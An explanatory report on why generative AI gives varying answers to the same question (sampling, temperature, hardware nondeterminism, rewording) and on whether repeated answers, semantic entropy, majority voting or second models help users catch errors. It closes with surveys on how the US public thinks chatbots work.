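# How users' mental models of generative AI's variable answers affect their ability to oversee it

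## Mental models, variable answers and oversight

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or other material in response to a request. The best known are chatbots, which run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Unlike a pocket calculator, a chatbot may give different answers to the same question. Some of its answers are wrong, so users have to decide which ones to accept. Researchers in human-computer interaction study how people understand this behaviour, and whether understanding it better helps them catch mistakes.

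Engineers at the AI developer Thinking Machines sent the open model Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at a setting that in theory allows only one reply (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). They got 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. Both answers are true because Queens is part of New York City, but a user who asked twice, got one of each and did not know the geography would have to interpret the difference.

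How a user interprets a changed answer depends on their mental model, the internal picture of how a system works or behaves that they use to predict what it will do. Someone who pictures a chatbot as a search through stored facts will expect the same question to return the same fact, and may take a changed answer for a malfunction or a correction. Someone who pictures it as choosing words by a weighted dice roll will not be surprised by the change, and may wonder how often the answers are false.

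A functional mental model is knowledge of how to use a system, and a structural one adds knowledge of how the system works inside. Most drivers know that the brake pedal slows the car and that braking takes longer on a wet road, but could not describe the hydraulics. For a chatbot, "ask again and the answer may change" is functional knowledge, while "the program draws each word at random from a set of probabilities" is structural. It isn't obvious that structural knowledge is more useful for checking answers. Knowing about the random draw does not tell people which subjects the system gets wrong. They may learn from experience that it makes mistakes with dates, for example, without ever hearing of the draw. Surveys can show what the public believes, but a full structural account is hard for anyone to learn because the variation has several causes.

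### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random in proportion to them, a step called sampling. The drawn token is added to the text the model uses to score the next one, so a single different word early on can change the rest of the reply.

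A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If token *i* has score *y* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all *N* candidates. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and only three words are in the running, with invented scores of 3 for Canberra, 2 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne. At a temperature of 1 the exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 28.47, and dividing each by that total gives its probability. At a temperature of 0.5 every score doubles before the exponential step, to 6, 4 and 0, and the exponentials become 403.4, 54.6 and 1.

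| Candidate | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | 3 | 70.5% | 87.9% |
| Sydney | 2 | 25.9% | 11.9% |
| Melbourne | 0 | 3.5% | 0.2% |

About one user in four reads that the capital is Sydney at the higher temperature, and about one in eight at the lower one. Lowering the temperature makes the top-scoring token more likely but doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and always takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Every user here would then read Canberra, but they would all read Sydney if the model had given Sydney the top score.

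### What remains at "deterministic" settings

Greedy decoding should eliminate the variation, and many developers assume that it does. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran eight multiple-choice tasks ten times on each of five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, with the temperature at 0 and the random seed fixed. They counted the questions on which all ten runs picked the same option, and separately those on which all ten produced the same text.

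With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on 99.6% of a set of logic puzzles, but the text matched on only 36.8%. On college mathematics, the option matched on half the questions and the text matched on none. Longer outputs tended to agree less. Some of the disagreement may come from the hand-written rules that extracted the chosen option from each reply, and the models are now old. The finding that wording varied more than answers is more durable. A reader could ignore most of the differences between runs, but on some tasks the answer changed too.

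The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Such errors are usually tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two replies differed from that word on.

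Researchers ran four small open models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (how many requests the machine handles together). For one reasoning model at a common 16-bit precision, accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. That contest has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. On a larger mathematics set, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation disappeared on the contest and fell to 0.12 points on the larger set.

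Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to parallel threads on the chip, which may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines quotes that explanation and rejects it, noting that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gave results identical to the last bit. The company attributes the variation to server load instead. A server groups requests that arrive together, and the size of the group affects how the chip splits up its sums, so one person's answer depends on how busy the service is at that moment. When the engineers rewrote the relevant operations so that group size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical. In a speed test, however, their best version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

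That is good evidence, at least for the system the company tested. The earlier results fit it too. Yuan and colleagues varied batch size, among other things, and Atil and colleagues got fully repeatable output from a small Llama model on their own machines once they turned off the usual speed optimisations. Users of an online service can't see these details, so a person could have a correct structural model of sampling, set the temperature to 0, and still be surprised when the answers vary.

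### Rewording and new versions

*Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of AI tools that analyse customer comments, treats an exact repeat, with the prompt, documents and provider settings all fixed, as a stricter test than a rewording. The term "output variability" applies only to exact repeats. But people seldom repeat a question word for word, and a rewording can look to them like the same request.

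Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured the effect of rewording questions on 13 models, using two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. A language model wrote the rewordings, automatic filters removed those that changed the meaning, and human annotators who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed with the filters in 92% to 98% of cases. Rewording usually changed average accuracy by less than five points, but results on individual questions varied far more. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 was right on 38.3% in the original wording and on 37.4% averaged over all the wordings, but it was right in every wording on only 25.0%, so about a third of its correct answers depended on how the question was worded.

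The factual part of the study probably understates the variation because it recorded only whether an answer was right, wrong or missing, so two different wrong answers counted as the same result. However, some of the measured variation may be run-to-run noise, which the deterministic settings the researchers relied on do not entirely rule out.

A second study, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), helps show how large that noise is. It reran four models with identical greedy settings on 6,596 wordings of school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results flipped between right and wrong, about evenly in both directions, with a rate of 2.2% for Qwen3 8B. In Faghih and colleagues' data, the same model got different results on two randomly chosen wordings of one GSM8K problem about 11% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two teams used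 different rewordings, but it suggests that wording affects results several times more than server noise does. At the higher temperatures used in everyday chat, ordinary sampling adds further variation.

Answers also change when the model changes. A provider can replace the model behind a product name without announcing it (a silent update), and what users learned about the old model may then mislead them about the new one. The changes can be large even from one release to the next. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tracks how often a model guesses at a factual question when it does not know the answer, and in September 2026 it reported a fall from 92% to 51% with the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That release was public, so attentive users had a reason to revise their expectations, but after a silent update they would have only the answers themselves as evidence of a change.

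### How much outputs vary, by what one counts

Measurements of answer variability from 2026 range from negligible to large, mostly because they count different things. Counting distinct texts gives the highest figures. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeating the exact same prompt at temperature 0 produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text.

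How much answers vary also depends on the kind of question. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) describes a test in which a DeepSeek model filled in the same 44-question form about the same scientific paper eight times. The answers had an average similarity of 0.664, where 1 means identical. Answers to descriptive questions, such as which data a study used, scored 0.750, while answers to questions about the quality of the reporting scored 0.586. Such scores also fall when only the phrasing changes, so they do not show how often the substance differed.

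Measured variation is smaller when answers are counted as successes or failures, and smallest when scores are averaged over a whole test. For *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of whether language models can operate particle physics software, researchers ran ten model set-ups five times each. Of the 280 pairs of set-up and task, 49 (more than one in six) passed on some runs and failed on others. Yet each set-up's average score barely changed between runs, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Variation that small is acceptable to developers comparing models, but the stable average is less reassuring to a person who runs one task once, because that person sees only a single result.

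Much of this evidence comes from small models or from models that researchers host themselves, and none of it gives a rate for the leading chatbots of late 2026. It still seems safe to assume that those chatbots' test scores can stay stable even when a fair number of their individual answers change.

### Variation and unpredictable error

Variability and unreliability are separate properties, and a system can have either one without the other, though they are easy to confuse. The Feynman replies varied, but neither birthplace was false. An imaginary program might multiply short numbers perfectly but give a different wrong product each time the numbers exceed ten digits. Despite this variation, a user who has noticed the pattern knows exactly when to use a calculator instead. That user knows the program's error boundary, the field's term for the line between the cases a system gets right and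 the cases it gets wrong.

The opposite combination, a consistent but wrong answer, is more dangerous because the output gives no sign of the error. A model at temperature 0 that ranks Sydney above Canberra as Australia's capital will answer Sydney every time, while getting most other capitals right. Its consistency (how far repeated outputs agree with one another) is perfect, and the user has no way to guess that Australia is the exception. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), researchers ran several models five times on a set of exam questions about Scrum, a project management method. No model's score moved by more than 1.6 percentage points between runs, but the study found recurring error patterns and warns against taking low variability for correctness.

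Current models still make many errors that are hard to foresee. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had a guessing rate of 59% at its highest effort setting, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%. The rate covers only questions the model cannot answer correctly, so it does not mean that 59% of all answers are wrong, and the same firm ranked Astra second among all models for factual knowledge. A strong record on most questions makes the remaining guesses harder to spot. The rate also does not measure whether the guesses vary. A model might invent a new date each time or repeat the same false one, and a user who asked twice would notice only the first kind of error, so agreement between answers is at best indirect evidence that they are true.

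A user's mental model can be wrong about either of these two points without being wrong about the other. Someone may know that answers change but not where the errors are, or have a good sense of which subjects the AI handles poorly but still believe that a repeated question always gets the same answer.

### What a study of oversight has to measure

Oversight here means a person's ability to notice, question and correct or stop a system's output or action. In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) draw on older research on aircraft and industrial plants to explain why this is hard. Automation there moved people from doing a task to monitoring a machine that did it, and monitoring was tedious and surprisingly demanding. In one study they cite, air traffic controllers detected conflicts between aircraft less well with an unreliable aid than with no aid. Generative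 AI similarly moves people from writing text to checking what the system has written.

Simkute and colleagues add that a system which gives different outputs for the same input is less reliable from the user's perspective, and so harder to monitor, and that an opaque system makes it hard to form an accurate mental model. Both points are plausible, but they rest largely on parallels with other kinds of machine. Experiments are needed to test whether variation in itself makes people worse at checking text.

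Such experiments use several measures that are easy to confuse. Trust is an attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Overreliance means acting on wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting correct ones. People in a hurry can report low trust and still copy the answer, so researchers cannot tell from a questionnaire alone what people would do.

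Counting how often people follow the system isn't enough either. If a reader gets 100 answers, 80 of them right, and accepts them all, the reader accepts 20 errors. If a warning then leads the reader to reject every second answer without looking at it, the reader will on average accept 10 errors and reject 40 good answers. A careless researcher could report the lower trust and halved overreliance as success, but the reader now makes the right call on 50 answers instead of 80 and is no better at telling good answers from bad ones.

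The missing ability is discrimination, which means telling right answers from wrong ones. It differs from calibration, which means having confidence that matches the actual rate of correct answers. A reader who feels 80% sure of each of those 100 answers, 80 of which are correct, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

To support a claim about oversight, researchers need to know which outputs are correct and record separately what participants did with the correct and incorrect ones. If the claim is that people correct errors, researchers must also check the finished work, since a person can sense that something is off and then change the wrong part. For a system that takes actions, such as sending messages or changing files, it also matters whether the person intervened before the action took effect. Studies that measure only trust or understanding can still be useful because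 they show whether a message got through, but they don't show whether anyone caught more mistakes as a result.

### The advice to tell users about variability

Designers had to decide what to tell users before much of this evidence existed. In *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, an influential set of recommendations from IBM, Weisz, He and colleagues (2024) adopt the term "generative variability" for outputs that differ in character or quality when the user's input stays the same. They ask whether this variability breaks an old rule of interface design, that users should not have to wonder whether the same action will have the same effect. Their six principles tell designers to design responsibly and to design for mental models, appropriate trust and reliance, generative variability, co-creation and imperfection.

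Two of the principles address variable answers. The one on mental models includes orienting users to variability, so that they know one request may produce several different results. The one on generative variability includes generating multiple outputs, hidden or visible, which raises the chance that one of them suits the user. This second strategy makes most sense where variety is welcome and the user can judge what fits, as with logos or opening lines. With a factual question, users often cannot judge the outputs because they don't already know the answer.

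Weisz and colleagues developed the principles from a literature review, feedback from design practitioners, checks against existing applications and use by two product teams. This process can show that designers find the advice clear and usable, but it did not test whether people who use the resulting products detect more errors. As a way to improve oversight, the advice is therefore a hypothesis. For it to work, a notice or a display of several answers would have to change what users expect, and the new expectation would then have to make them more suspicious of wrong answers than of right ones. Users who learn only that answers vary might instead doubt everything equally, like the reader with the warning, or stop being bothered when two answers conflict.

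## What repeated answers can reveal about errors

Telling users that answers vary can help them catch mistakes only if the variation carries some information about which answers are wrong. The simplest way to get that information is to ask the same question again and compare the answers. Probability theory can show how much an ideal user would learn from this, if that user reasons correctly and knows how often the model errs and how often its errors repeat. Real users know neither figure, but the calculation gives a standard to judge them by.

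### A worked example

Suppose a model is given 1,000 questions. It always answers 700 of them correctly. On another 100, the stubborn questions, it gives the same wrong answer every time. On the remaining 200, the coin-flip questions, each attempt is equally likely to produce the right answer or one particular wrong answer, regardless of earlier attempts.

A user who asks every question once gets 700 right answers from the first group and about 100 from the coin-flip questions, so about 80% of the answers are right. About half of the 200 errors come from questions the model gets wrong every time, and the rest come from the coin-flip questions.

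Now the user asks every question again. The 700 consistently right answers and the 100 stubborn errors stay the same. Of the 200 coin-flip questions, about 50 are right twice, 50 wrong twice, 50 right then wrong, and 50 wrong then right. The two answers therefore match on 900 questions, and 750 of those (83.3%) are right. A matching second answer raises the chance that the first was right by only about three percentage points.

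The answers disagree on the remaining 100 questions. The first answer was wrong on 50 of these, so the disagreements expose 50 of the 200 original errors, or 25%. The first answer was right on the other 50, so a user who rejected every first answer that the second contradicted would reject as many right answers as wrong ones.

More attempts follow the same pattern. A coin-flip question gives *n* right answers in a row with probability (1/2)ⁿ, and *n* wrong ones with the same probability, so

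$$P(\text{right} \mid n \text{ answers agree}) = \frac{0.7 + 0.2 \times (1/2)^n}{0.8 + 0.4 \times (1/2)^n}$$

The numerator is the share of questions on which all *n* answers are right, and the denominator is that share plus the share on which all *n* are wrong in the same way.

| Answers per question | Agreed answers that are right | First-answer errors exposed | Right first answers also flagged |
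| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 83.3% | 50 of 200 (25%) | 50 |
| 3 | 85.3% | 75 of 200 (37.5%) | 75 |
| 5 | 86.9% | 94 of 200 (47%) | 94 |
| 10 | 87.5% | just under 100 of 200 (50%) | just under 100 |

After ten attempts, almost every coin-flip question has produced both of its answers, and further attempts add practically nothing. Repeated asking can't help the user tell the 100 consistent errors from the 700 reliable answers, because the answers in both groups stay the same.

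Disagreement between repeated answers is still a useful warning. It raises the chance that the first answer is wrong from 20% to 50%, so a user with time to check 50 answers would find about 25 errors by choosing ones where the repeats disagreed, compared with about 10 by choosing at random. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because even after ten matching answers, the shared answer is wrong one time in eight.

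A user with a slightly different mental model would get this badly wrong. Suppose the user also knows that the model is right 80% of the time, but believes that every attempt at every question has an 80% chance of being right. If there is only one possible wrong answer, two attempts would both be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so the user would conclude that two matching answers are right 94% of the time. After ten matching answers, the user would put the chance of an error below one in a million. This user correctly sees each answer as a random draw and knows the overall accuracy, but wrongly assumes that the errors are independent.

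*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) expresses the same contrast in a formula for the error that remains after several samples. Taking two samples reduces a 20% error rate to 4% if errors are fully independent, but leaves it at 20% if they are perfectly correlated.

The number of errors a repeat catches also depends on whether the wrong answers match each other. If the model gave a different wrong answer each time it failed a coin-flip question, repeating each question once would flag all 100 errors. Two thirds of the flagged first answers would then be wrong, instead of half.

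### Taking the majority answer

Developers use the same idea to get better answers without involving the user. In majority voting, also known as self-consistency, software samples several solutions to a problem and returns the most frequent final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports the result that made the method popular, in which a vote over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on the school mathematics test GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The guide explains that voting can work even when only 30% of samples are right, provided the wrong ones are spread over many different answers.

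In the worked example, voting leaves accuracy at 80%. On every coin-flip question, the right answer and the one wrong answer are equally likely, so each is equally likely to win the vote. If the wrong answers were scattered, the right answer would nearly always be the most frequent of the ten, and accuracy would approach 90%.

Voting can also do harm. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over many attempts will almost always choose the wrong one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting does harm on 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, using 64 samples per question from two small models. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the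 first model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second, because the gains were larger than the losses, though less common. Both models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so voting would probably hurt stronger models on fewer questions.

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this changes how their errors are distributed. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two sizes of the open model Qwen3 with the reasoning mode on and off, drawing eight answers to each of 1,171 problems, and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For example, if six of the eight answers are wrong, and four of those give one value and two give another, then 7 of the 15 possible pairs of wrong answers match, a chance of 47%.

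Reasoning raised this chance in all ten pairings of model size and test. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 30% to 49%. But reasoning also made errors rarer. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. A user of a reasoning model sees fewer errors, but a second attempt is more likely to repeat the ones that remain.

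### Semantic entropy

Comparing final answers is easy when they are numbers or option letters. With ordinary sentences, software first has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a method for this. They sample ten answers to a question, and a language model judges whether each pair of answers implies each other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" do, as replies to a question about the capital of France, so they go into one group. The method then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

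$$SE = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

In the simpler of the paper's two versions, *p* is the share of the sampled answers that fall into group *c*. If seven of ten answers say that Australia's capital is Canberra and three say it is Sydney, the entropy is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) = 0.250 + 0.361 = 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten had the same meaning, and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten had different meanings. If all ten were worded differently, counting each wording as a separate answer would also give 2.30, even though the answers have only two meanings.

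The researchers tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, biology, web search questions and arithmetic, using open models available at the time. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording and 0.70 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

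For comparison, semantic entropy would score about 0.69 on the imaginary model from the worked example. It would separate coin-flip questions from the rest almost perfectly, but it would give stubborn errors the same entropy of 0 as reliable answers, and it would flag the 100 coin-flip questions on which the first answer happened to be right. A score near 0.8 is therefore a good result, though the method still ranks many errors as safe.

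Grouping answers by meaning also produces false alarms. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software treated these as different meanings and flagged the answer as unreliable, although both were correct.

For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had software break each passage into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and ask the model those questions afresh. On 150 claims from short biographies by GPT-4, this found false claims better than asking the model to check itself. The method can therefore point to a doubtful claim within a longer reply. A user who regenerated the whole biography would struggle to do this, because the second version might cover different facts.

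### Errors that come back every time

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception. Later studies have tried to measure how much this limitation matters.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 samples per question and separated the errors that had the same meaning every time from those that varied. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors, depending on the model and the set of questions, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated errors, about as well as guessing or worse. Part of this drop follows from the definition of semantic entropy, which measures how much answers vary in meaning and so cannot single out errors that don't vary. More surprisingly, a classifier trained to read the model's internal activity also did worse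 on the repeated errors, falling from 0.92 to 0.79 in one test, because these errors resembled right answers even inside the model.

The same researchers compared models with one billion to 72 billion parameters. In larger models, varying errors were much rarer, while repeated errors were about as common or slightly more so. In the worked example, this would be like the model becoming reliably correct on 100 of the coin-flip questions. Its accuracy would rise to 85%, but 100 of its 150 remaining errors would be repeated ones, so asking again could expose at most 50. Asking again can therefore be a less effective check on a better model.

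Estimates of how often errors repeat vary widely. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of a small Llama model's false answers to general knowledge questions were identical in all ten runs. That figure excludes errors that were repeated in different words.

Agreement among repeated answers is a less reliable sign of correctness on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On the same test of graduate-level science that Bahuguna used, the largest model's answers reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so answers with high agreement were only slightly less likely to be wrong. Agreement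 was more informative for a smaller model that worked step by step, whose error rate was 42% overall and 28% where agreement was high.

Ding also tested three Claude models on 48 of these questions, with ten samples each. When agreement was high, the error rate fell from 37% to 20% for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 42% to 36% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7. The sample is small, and some of the answer keys may be wrong. The multiple-choice format also inflates agreement, because models favour certain option letters regardless of content. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of one GPT-4.1 model fell from 50% to 29%. These figures should not be applied to everyday questions, but they show that the value of agreement depends heavily on the model and the task.

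Some errors that survive an exact repeat give way when the user changes the wording, as in the tests by Faghih and colleagues. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, took factual questions that two mid-sized open models had answered wrongly and tried about ten rewordings of each, with varied instructions and sampling settings. At least one variation produced the right answer for 62% of the questions. For 36% none did. (They call errors in this last group "confabulations", while Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that change from run to run.)

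Users who rephrased a question from the 62% would typically still get a wrong answer on most attempts. On a typical question in that group, the right answer appeared under only 17% of the rewordings for one model and 13% for the other. A model that is wrong under every wording may still give different answers, and those errors show up as disagreement. Detectors based on uncertainty missed the two kinds of error about equally often, 34% and 36% of the time. With an added instruction inviting it to say "I don't know", the model expressed uncertainty at least once on most of the questions it never got right. The detectors missed half of the few false answers that it still asserted every time.

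### Answers from different models

Asking a second model can expose stubborn errors, but it can also cast doubt on correct answers. Suppose the second model is right on 50 of the 100 stubborn questions and, on the other 50, gives the same wrong answer as the first model 60% of the time. It then repeats 30 of the stubborn errors and exposes the other 70. Asking the first model again, however many times, would expose none of them. But if the second model is also wrong on 35 of the 700 questions that the first model always gets right, the comparison casts doubt on those 35 correct answers.

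*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A user who compares two of the best chatbots may therefore get a less independent second opinion than the different brands suggest.

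Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because almost any model is likely to choose certain wrong answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this by using other models to estimate how likely each wrong answer was to be chosen. Pairs among the 38 models studied still shared more errors than expected. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the average was 0.17 for pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.09 for those whose writing differed most. Choosing dissimilar models seems to reduce shared errors, but the study did not test whether it improves a user's checks.

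With free-form answers the overlap may be smaller. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one Qwen model's repeated errors also appeared consistently in a larger Llama model. This figure is compatible with the earlier one because it requires more than a single matching answer and counts all of the Qwen model's repeated errors, including those on questions the Llama model got right. The low overlap still supports using a second model to check for repeated errors. Adding information from inside a second model to the researchers' trained classifier raised its score on these errors from 0.79 to 0.87 in the test described above.

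Exposing a disagreement is easier than resolving it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The study attributes the vote's shortfall to these shared errors, though a vote that counts weak and strong models equally could fall short of the best model even without them. Yao, Mathew and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs*, instead estimated each model's reliability and took it into account when combining answers. On three sets of questions, this beat earlier methods at picking out true answers and withholding false ones.

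Letting a second model overrule the first can lose correct answers, just as discarding flagged answers can. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separates "rescues", where the change corrects an error, from "regressions", where it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Overrides by another model could improve a weaker model's answers, but the experiments did not show that this works better than using the more accurate model alone.

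### From ideal users to real ones

Theory cannot show whether people draw these inferences. In the worked example, an ideal user who is 80% sure of the first answer should become 83% sure if the second answer matches and 50% sure if it does not. A real user does not know how many of the questions are stubborn, and two matching answers look the same whether or not the errors are independent. That user might treat ten matching replies as ten independent pieces of evidence, take a single contradiction as proof that the first answer was wrong, or never think of asking twice. What users do depends partly on what they believe is happening when a chatbot answers.

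## Surveys and interviews on how people think generative AI works

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does when someone asks it a question. The largest group, 45%, said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the most accurate description, that it uses patterns it has learned to guess which words should come next. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer. Mishra (2026) calculated these figures in *How do people think AI works* from the pollsters' full public dataset.

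With four options, people choosing at random would be right 25% of the time, so the 28% who answered correctly probably include many who guessed. But guessing can't explain the whole pattern, because far more than a quarter chose the database and far fewer chose the human writer. Many respondents must have had some idea of how the AI works, and the most common was that it searches for answers.

Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the right description and 44% choosing the database. The poll's margin of error is 3.2 points for the whole sample and about six points for a group the size of the 30% who use chatbots at least sometimes, so regular users might understand slightly more or slightly less than everyone else. But the poll provides no evidence that people learn how a chatbot produces an answer by using it.

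Frequent users did better on a question about training. Overall, 39% knew that AI systems learn to write from huge amounts of text, while 33% believed that programmers wrote down rules for writing and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Someone can know that a model learns from text and still think that it stores the text and looks it up.

The view of AI as a database also fits how people use chatbots. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, the most common use that people described in their own words was search and research. One man called AI a tutor, job counselor and database "rolled into one". People who ask a chatbot the questions they used to type into Google have little reason to suspect that it produces answers differently.

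### Knowing that AI can be wrong

The Searchlight pollsters also asked what it means for an AI to "hallucinate", the usual term for presenting invented or false information as fact. About half (51%) answered correctly. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Among non-users, 52% answered correctly, compared with 49% of users, a gap well within the margin of error.

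Mishra concludes that half the public does not know that AI can make things up, but a larger survey suggests that many people know chatbots make mistakes without knowing the technical word for them. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Only 40% said they knew what people mean when they say that AI is hallucinating, yet 53% said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. Respondents' answers to five other statements show that they were fairly well informed about errors but less sure what causes them.

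| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A definitive answer from AI might still be wrong | 74% | 20% | 5% |
| AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| With a well-written prompt, AI will always tell the truth | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| AI only makes things up when someone misuses it | 15% | 36% | 49% |
| AI connected to the internet will never make things up | 9% | 24% | 68% |

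The first two statements are easy to accept because they mean only that an error is possible. Some people also agree with almost anything in a questionnaire, but that can't explain the last row, where two thirds correctly disagreed. The responses about prompts and misuse are more revealing, since about half of the respondents rejected each statement and about a third had no view. Many people who know that AI makes mistakes are apparently unsure whether a careful user can prevent them.

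People can also know that generative AI makes errors without knowing where its error boundary lies. In the same survey, 26% of adults said they believe generative AI can tell true from false, while 48% disagreed. Neither opinion helps a person decide whether to believe a particular date or dosage.

### The missing question about repeated answers

No pollster seems to have asked the public directly whether a chatbot gives the same answer when asked the same question twice, or what it would mean if the answer changed.

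The Searchlight question is a poor substitute because its options don't firmly predict whether a respondent expects answers to vary. Someone may know that a chatbot guesses the next word and still expect the same guess every time, as greedy decoding is supposed to produce, while someone who thinks it uses a database may expect the answer to change whenever someone updates the database. Chatbots could also already search the web when the question was asked. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, an interview study discussed below, notes that a chatbot with a search tool does retrieve documents. The chatbot still composes its reply word by word, but a respondent who had watched it open several web pages might reasonably have picked the database as the nearest option.

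A better survey would cover wording and facts separately, because a chatbot's wording changes far more often. To measure whether people expect variation, pollsters could describe two people who type the same question on the same day and ask whether they will see the same text, the same facts or neither. To measure whether people know what to do about variation, pollsters could then ask which answer, if any, they would believe if the facts differed.

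The polls described here also cover only US adults, and people elsewhere may use other products, in languages the models handle less well.

### Use, confidence and willingness to use AI

Public understanding may have changed since the Searchlight poll, because use has grown quickly. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 US adults in July and August 2026. Of these, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. The share who said they understood the basics of how AI works rose from 50% to 59%. But respondents scored an average of 48% when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate.

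Daily users were much more confident but hardly better informed. While 82% said they understood the basics, their average score was 49%. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor, says that use appears to raise confidence faster than knowledge. She may be right, but a single survey can't rule out that confident people take up AI more readily. The sample was also a weighted panel of online volunteers, not a random one. Still, the result is consistent with Searchlight's, though the two surveys used different questions and were a year apart.

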